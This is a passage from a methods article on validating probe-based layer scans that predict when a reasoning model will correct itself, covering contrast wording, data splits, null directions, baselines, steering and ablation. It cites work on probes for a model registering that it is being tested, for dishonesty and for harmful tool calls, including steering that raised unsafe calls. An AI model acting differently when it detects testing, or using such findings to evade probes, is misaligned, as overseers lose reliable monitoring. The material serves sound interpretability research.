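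Steering with the features that made "wait" more likely often produced "WaitWait" and little else, so some of them may represent hardly more than the word. Features that made "wait" less likely had more varied effects. One sent the model back to its first approach, which is a kind of revision even though the feature lowers the chance of "wait". Another made the model repeat that it did not know, and another made it recall unrelated facts. These descriptions come from steering one passage about prime numbers. In a follow-up that tested four features on 100 maths problems, a language model scored them between 31 and 83 out of 100 for producing the expected behaviour, so the labels are approximate.

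Studies of reflection also use similar names for different contrasts. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) appends different instructions to deliberately flawed reasoning. One of its directions runs from instructions that discourage reflection to instructions that trigger it, such as "Wait". Such a direction represents the model's response to an instruction, whereas Ward and colleagues looked for what precedes unprompted backtracking.

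A correction representation could track correctness, registering an error, being about to revise, or writing the words of a revision. The table shows which of these each result fits best.

| Result | Closest meaning |
|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues: direction from the previous sentence | An influence on whether the model revises, present long before it is about to |
| Cheng and colleagues: confidence direction | An assessment that makes revision more or less likely; possibly related to correctness |
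| Cheng and colleagues: commitment direction | Being about to revise, mixed with the words of the revision |
| Jiang and colleagues: direction for being on course | As for confidence |
| Tsui: conversational-role direction | None of the four; a condition that affects whether the model uses what it knows |
| McKenzie and colleagues: 26 features | Correctness, in the sense of being on topic; perhaps registering an error |
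| McKenzie and colleagues: features labelled with mistakes and apologies | Writing the words, beginning slightly before them |
| *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*: reversals | A change of answer without any words; no direction |

None of these results clearly isolates error detection. The 26 features of McKenzie and colleagues are the best candidates, but they might respond to any off-topic text, whether or not the model treats it as a mistake.

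This evidence counts against a single correction direction, one that rises whenever a model is about to correct itself. The confidence and commitment directions control the same behaviour but are almost perpendicular, "Wait" produces corrections with almost no movement along the role direction, and Ward and colleagues' direction is active nearly everywhere. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a given model has directions which change how often it backtracks. Confidence is the strongest candidate for a common factor, since two groups found it with different contrasts in different models. Ward and colleagues' direction may partly capture confidence too, because low confidence could well be present a sentence before the model backtracks. Comparing the three directions in one model would test this.

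In the pens example, a high "correction" score at the full stop could therefore come from low confidence, from the wrong answer in the context or from the approaching "Wait". Measuring each with its own direction would be more informative than using one direction for all three. If confidence falls at "92" and the "Wait" score rises only at the full stop, the scan at least gives an order of events that an intervention can test.

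## How to validate a layer scan

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a 32-layer reasoning model represents an upcoming correction before writing it. The model has written eight solutions to each of 400 arithmetic problems, and the pens answer is one of these 3,200 solutions. A correction direction scores highest at layer 20, at the full stop before "Wait". The steps below, taken in order, test this result, and each guards against a particular false conclusion.

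### Name the event and its matched non-events

A search for "Wait" finds rechecks as well as corrections, and Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly recheck answers they go on to keep. Good annotation guidelines separate rechecks from corrections. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason towards explanations, counts simple contrast words only if they mark an actual correction. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) distinguishes verifying, where the model double-checks a step without abandoning it, from backtracking, where it rejects the current path.

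Here the event could be the model replacing an answer it stated earlier. The researcher would mark the last token before the sentence that rejects the old answer. Some replacements turn a right answer into a wrong one and need a separate label.

Each correction also needs matched non-events, taken from a similar point in another solution to the same problem. Useful ones are rechecks that confirm the answer and wrong answers that the model never revisits. If the score is as high before a confirming recheck as before a correction, the direction tracks rechecking. If it is as high after a wrong answer that the model never revisits, the direction may track errors or low confidence.

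Labels can be unreliable too. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied when models propose harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and used language models to judge the replies. For one 70-billion-parameter model, two judges disagreed on 58.93 per cent of 952 candidate replies, and the estimated benefit of an intervention ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 percentage points depending on the judge. Replaced answers are probably easier to judge than harmful calls, but the researcher should still have two judges label a sample and report how often they disagree.

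### Vary the wording of the contrast

The scan's direction came from one contrast set, and another set might have put the peak at a different layer. Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for directions that represent code correctness. They tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data, method, token position and prompt wording, and used each direction to pick the correct program out of four. No combination was best everywhere. Method was the only choice that gave consistent results across both benchmarks, with the difference in means generally beating principal component analysis.

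The best tokens to read depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 per cent accuracy, while reading only the last token gave 48 to 54 per cent. On HumanEval, which has more basic tasks, the last token gave 65 to 75 per cent and averaging gave 50 to 64 per cent. The wording of the prompts also mattered. On BigCodeBench, last-token directions from prompts that asked about correctness were 63 to 69 per cent accurate when the test prompts also asked about it, but 37 to 55 per cent accurate when the test prompts showed only the task and the code.

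A researcher could build eight contrast sets, some from the model's own corrections and some from differently worded instructions, and scan the same solutions with each set. If only one set gives a peak at the full stop, the peak probably comes from that set's wording rather than from a property of the model.

Contrasting programs that are almost identical can also mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues made faulty programs by changing one small thing in a correct one, such as replacing "==" with "!=", so that the two differed in little except the fault. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction scored 83.3 per cent on new pairs of the same kind. When used to pick the correct program from four real candidates, it scored only 19.6 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A direction built from faulty programs that models had written reached 56.7 per cent. For corrections, the equivalent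 shortcut would be to insert errors into finished solutions. The resulting direction might work only on inserted errors, so the test has to use corrections that the model made by itself.

### Split the data by problem

The eight solutions to a problem share its numbers and its difficulty. If some are used to find the direction and others to test it, the direction can score well just by detecting which problem a solution belongs to. All eight therefore belong in the same data split. Bonás and colleagues also keep translations, repeated replies and closely related requests in the same split. Each of their main test conditions has 800 replies from only 40 scenarios in 19 families, so they calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families.

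Splitting by problem does not remove the effect of difficulty, because every part of the data still contains hard and easy problems. Suppose half the stated answers are to hard problems, where the model corrects 40 per cent of them, and half are to easy ones, where it corrects 5 per cent. A score that measured only difficulty would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The remedy is to compare events and non-events within each problem and then average over the $P$ problems:

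$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \Pr\big(s_p^{+} > s_p^{-}\big).$$

Here $s_p^{+}$ and $s_p^{-}$ are the scores of a random event and a random non-event from problem $p$, and ties count as half. The difficulty score is the same for both, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. Comparing within problems therefore prevents us from mistaking a sign that the problem is hard for a sign that the model is about to correct itself.

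Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, scored correctness this way in six diffusion models that write code. The best layers had AUROCs from about 0.68 to 0.82. The method discards every problem whose attempts all passed or all failed, which left only 19 of 120 problems in one comparison.

### Choose the layer on separate data

If the researcher picks layer 20 because it did best on the test problems, it may have scored highest of the 32 layers by chance. Bonás and colleagues avoid this by using 35 scenarios to fit their directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to set the strength of the intervention and 40 for the final test. They fix each choice before the next stage. The researcher could divide the 400 problems similarly, into groups of 200, 60, 40 and 100.

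*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data, in models of brain recordings rather than text. Choosing on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data.

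The validation data also need enough cases of the behaviour being detected. For Qwen3.5-9B, Bonás and colleagues had 2,560 validation replies, but only two were unsafe, both from the same family. The best layer had a balanced accuracy of 96.91 per cent, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The probe reached that figure by catching both unsafe replies and wrongly flagging about 6 per cent of the safe ones. The researchers warn that this layer choice is unreliable. When they resampled the 11 families to calculate a confidence interval, about 35 per cent of the samples contained no unsafe replies, as expected from $(10/11)^{11} \approx 0.35$. Steering at the chosen layer later raised the share of unsafe replies from 0 to 76.51 per cent, so the layer was usable, but two unsafe replies were hardly enough to show that it was better than its neighbours.

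Fitting a direction can require fewer events than choosing a layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. They fixed one layer per model in advance and, because positives were scarce, kept no validation set. If a researcher finds only a handful of corrections, fixing a layer in advance would be safer than choosing the best of 32.

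Validation data should also resemble the test data. In the BigCodeBench experiment, choosing the layer with the artificial pairs gave the 19.6 per cent above. Choosing it with separate examples of the real task raised this to 32.9 per cent, although the direction at each layer was the same.

A threshold needs separate data for the same reason. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect whether QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, registers that it is being tested. They compared 63 layers on 120 texts and kept the best, layer 63, which had an AUROC of 0.81. They then chose the threshold that worked best on the same texts, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.77. With 60 texts in each class, even an uninformative score would average a balanced accuracy of about 0.55 at its best threshold.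 They used this threshold only for description, but an alarm would need a threshold chosen on other data.

### Run null directions through the same choice of layer

Feng and colleagues also tested ten random directions at layer 63, whose AUROCs averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.10. But they tested these directions at only one layer, while the probe's 0.81 is the best result from 63 layers. If the layers were independent and random directions varied as much at each, the best of 63 would average about 0.74. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is probably lower. The probe still does better than random directions, but by less than the gap between 0.81 and 0.48 suggests.

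The null directions should therefore go through every step that the real one did. For our scan, the researcher would shuffle the labels of events and non-events within each problem, refit the direction at all 32 layers, choose a layer on the selection problems and record the score on the test problems. After $B$ such shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{B+1}.$$

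Repeating the scan with shuffled labels guards against treating a score as evidence of a correction signal when meaningless labels could produce the same score. Repeating the choice of layer in each shuffle makes a large difference. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of how models represent familiar and unfamiliar names, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.72 to 0.74 when every shuffle repeated the choice. A single shuffle gave 0.62 to 0.64.

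Null scores can be high even when the layer is chosen on separate data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average null score of 0.71 when one of 17 layers is chosen this way. As with Noël's random signs, shuffling leaves some of the real direction, and the selection favours layers where what remains points the right way, which makes the control rather strict.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, shows what a careful test can establish with 100 items. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 of 100 awkward requests and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. A probe predicted which it would do from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Five-fold cross-validation tested each item with a probe trained on other items, and a nested round of cross-validation within the training data determined how strongly to penalise large weights. Jalal-Kamali read every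 fourth layer and repeated the whole procedure with 200 label shuffles at each. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. From layer 16 onwards, it was higher than in any of the 200 shuffles.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Multiplying by the 20 layers, the simplest correction for testing so many, gives 0.1, which would not usually count as significant. The broad plateau makes luck an unlikely explanation, but recording the best layer in every shuffle would have tested it directly. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of where a property of proteins becomes readable in a model, recommends that each shuffle use the same labels at every layer, because neighbouring layers are correlated and a false signal tends to appear in several at once.

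### Compare the scan with the text and the token probabilities

A probe's high score might reflect only information that is obvious from the text. To test this, the researcher can train a classifier on word counts from the problem and the solution up to the scanned token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the more common class. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also tries classifiers based on pairs of words, short sequences of characters, and the length of the prompt alone.

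Simple methods such as word counts can perform nearly as well as probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found no visible advantage for its activation probe over word counts after comparing each with its own null. But some signal remained in the probe's scores after wording, sentiment, length and entropy were removed, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.587 for the null.

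The classifier also needs all the text the model has processed so far. *Why2Speak* found that, before the model reasoned, probes barely beat a classifier trained only on the prompt, but they clearly beat it afterwards. By then the activations could also reflect the written reasoning, which was not part of the classifier's input.

Word counts ignore word order and cannot detect an arithmetic error such as 6 × 17 = 92. A stronger comparison is a probe trained on another language model's activations for the same text. Jalal-Kamali trained such a probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had not written any of the replies. The probe reached 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the prompts themselves explained part of the larger model's result. The larger model may also extract more information from the prompts, so the remaining gap may not come entirely from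 information about its own upcoming reply.

Token probabilities are another baseline for a scan, since software can read them without access to the model's internal activations. Miglani and colleagues compared their probe for DiffuCoder with the entropy of its token probabilities, and found AUROCs of 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for entropy. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, the probe reached 0.677 and the probability of the written program reached 0.703. For corrections, the researcher should record the probability of "Wait" and similar words at the scanned token, and the probability the model gave to "92" when it wrote that number. If these probabilities predict corrections as well as the scan does, the scan may be accurate, but the researcher can't conclude that it reveals information absent from the output probabilities.

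### Test before the first correction word

Any score that includes the token "Wait" may only reflect the presence of that word. The researcher should therefore average only over tokens before the correction begins and report the score at several distances, such as 1, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Otherwise, the scan may seem to predict a correction when it only detects one in progress.

The possible explanations for a high score depend on how far it is from the correction. A high score at the full stop may reflect a preference for "Wait", while one at "make" comes too early to be a reaction to the written mistake. A further check is to score corrections that have no opening word, such as "That is 102, not 92". If the score rises before those too, a preference for "Wait" can't explain it.

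An early signal may also be too general. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be right, even when problem difficulty was balanced. A correction score that is high from the start of a solution could reflect the answer's likely correctness instead of an upcoming correction. To support a claim about an upcoming correction, the score should rise as the correction approaches and stay lower at matched points where none follows.

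### Test whole solutions and long contexts

Tests with equally many events and non-events hide how rare corrections are. Suppose corrections begin at 1 token in 200, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of them while going off at 5 per cent of other tokens. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 0.083.$$

A sample of 20,000 tokens would contain 100 corrections. The alarm would catch 90 of them and go off falsely 995 times, so about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of corrections and non-corrections, 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct in the original sample, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent.

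Tyagi and Heimersheim use balanced test sets but also report how many positives a probe catches at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is more informative for rare events. Even at that false-alarm rate, if a probe caught 90 per cent of the corrections here, only 31 per cent of its alarms would be correct. False alarms at neighbouring tokens are often related, so the researcher should also count each run of them as one alarm. Scoring whole solutions, with corrections at their natural rate, shows whether a probe with a good AUROC is useful as an alarm.

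A direction may change its meaning as the context grows, so a scan can also fail on long solutions. To test for this, the researcher can place several thousand tokens of other solved problems before the same events and non-events, then check whether the gap between their scores remains and whether the original threshold still works. The added text should include discussion of the same sums, since Lampinen and colleagues found reversals that affected only the topic of the conversation. The researcher can also group events and non-events in naturally long solutions by position and report the results for each group. If the scores hold up, the researcher can compare those at token 5,000 with those at token 50. Otherwise, a rise late in a solution might come from the length of the context rather than a correction.

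### Steer and ablate against random directions of equal size

A scan that passes all these tests may still read information that the model never uses. Steering along the direction tests whether it can change how often the model corrects itself. The researcher should count replaced answers instead of uses of "Wait", and count right and wrong answers separately.

Steering towards correct code should also improve the programs, and steering towards faulty code should make them worse. When Miglani and colleagues added their correctness direction to DiffuCoder's activations, steering towards faulty code lowered the share of tasks solved from 43.3 per cent to 29.8 per cent, but steering towards correct code also lowered it, to 38.8 per cent. With random directions, the model solved 42.9 per cent.

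A random direction is the minimum control, because any disturbance might change the behaviour, but it is sometimes too weak a test. In the larger models that Bonás and colleagues steered, random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.50 points, more than the 27.50 points for a real direction transferred from a smaller model. A shuffled direction is a mixture of real activations, so the model may be more sensitive to it than to a random one. Researchers should use both controls.

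The results of a scan also depend on steering strength. Jalal-Kamali steered Llama at layer 40 with strengths from −12 to 12, and the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0 to 86 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without steering. A typical activation at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest vectors were about as long as the activation. The shares at −3 and 3 were 16 and 50 per cent, which is better evidence of how the model behaves in its usual range.

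Ablation comes closer to testing what the model normally uses. When Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at every layer, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. However, a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions typically carries only about one ninetieth of an activation's length, so removing it may change far less than removing the real one. A fairer pair of interventions moves each activation equally far:

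$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v^\top h - m)\,\hat v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (\hat v^\top h - m)\,\hat r,$$

where $m$ is the mean score at non-events and $\hat r$ is a random unit direction. The first resets the correction score to its level at a typical non-event, and the second makes a change of the same size elsewhere. If only the first prevents corrections, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

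Feng and colleagues used a similar reset on individual neurons that were unusually active or inactive when QwQ-32B wrote about being tested. Resetting 30,000 of them lowered the probe score on prompts by 1.98, but resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control lowered it by 1.07. Without the control, the whole drop would have seemed specific to evaluation awareness.

### Publish every layer's score

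The last step is to publish the test score of all 32 layers, each with its null scores, its confidence interval and the number of corrections used to compute it. If layers 17 to 31 perform about equally well, reporting only layer 20 would wrongly suggest that the signal is located there. When Miglani and colleagues reconstructed their curves from saved results, the best layer changed in five of the six models. They also acknowledge that they chose layers using the same scores they reported. A scan of every fourth layer cannot show which of the layers in between comes first.

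The researcher should also report the score of the layer chosen in advance alongside the best score at any layer, as Ribeiro and colleagues do. For their artificial pairs on BigCodeBench, these were 19.6 and 36.8 per cent. The best score alone would overstate the performance a user could expect.

The table sets out what the researcher would need for each claim about the correction scan.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
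|---|---|---|
| Readable | The scores separate corrections from other points in a solution | A clear gap on new problems, at a layer chosen on separate data, above null directions that went through the same choice |
| Specific | The scores respond to corrections and not to rechecks, uncorrected errors or hard problems | A gap within each problem for every kind of non-event, similar results with several contrast wordings, and an advantage over text-only classifiers |
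| Predictive | The scores give warning before the correction starts | A gap before the first correction word, a fixed threshold that works in long and unselected solutions, the share of alarms that are right, and an advantage over token probabilities |
| Causally effective | Moving activations along the direction changes how often the model replaces an answer | Steering effects in both directions, larger than those of random and shuffled-label directions of equal size, with little other damage |
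| Ordinarily used | The model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes | Fewer corrections when the score returns to its non-event level, no such fall after random changes of equal size, and recovery when the original score returns |
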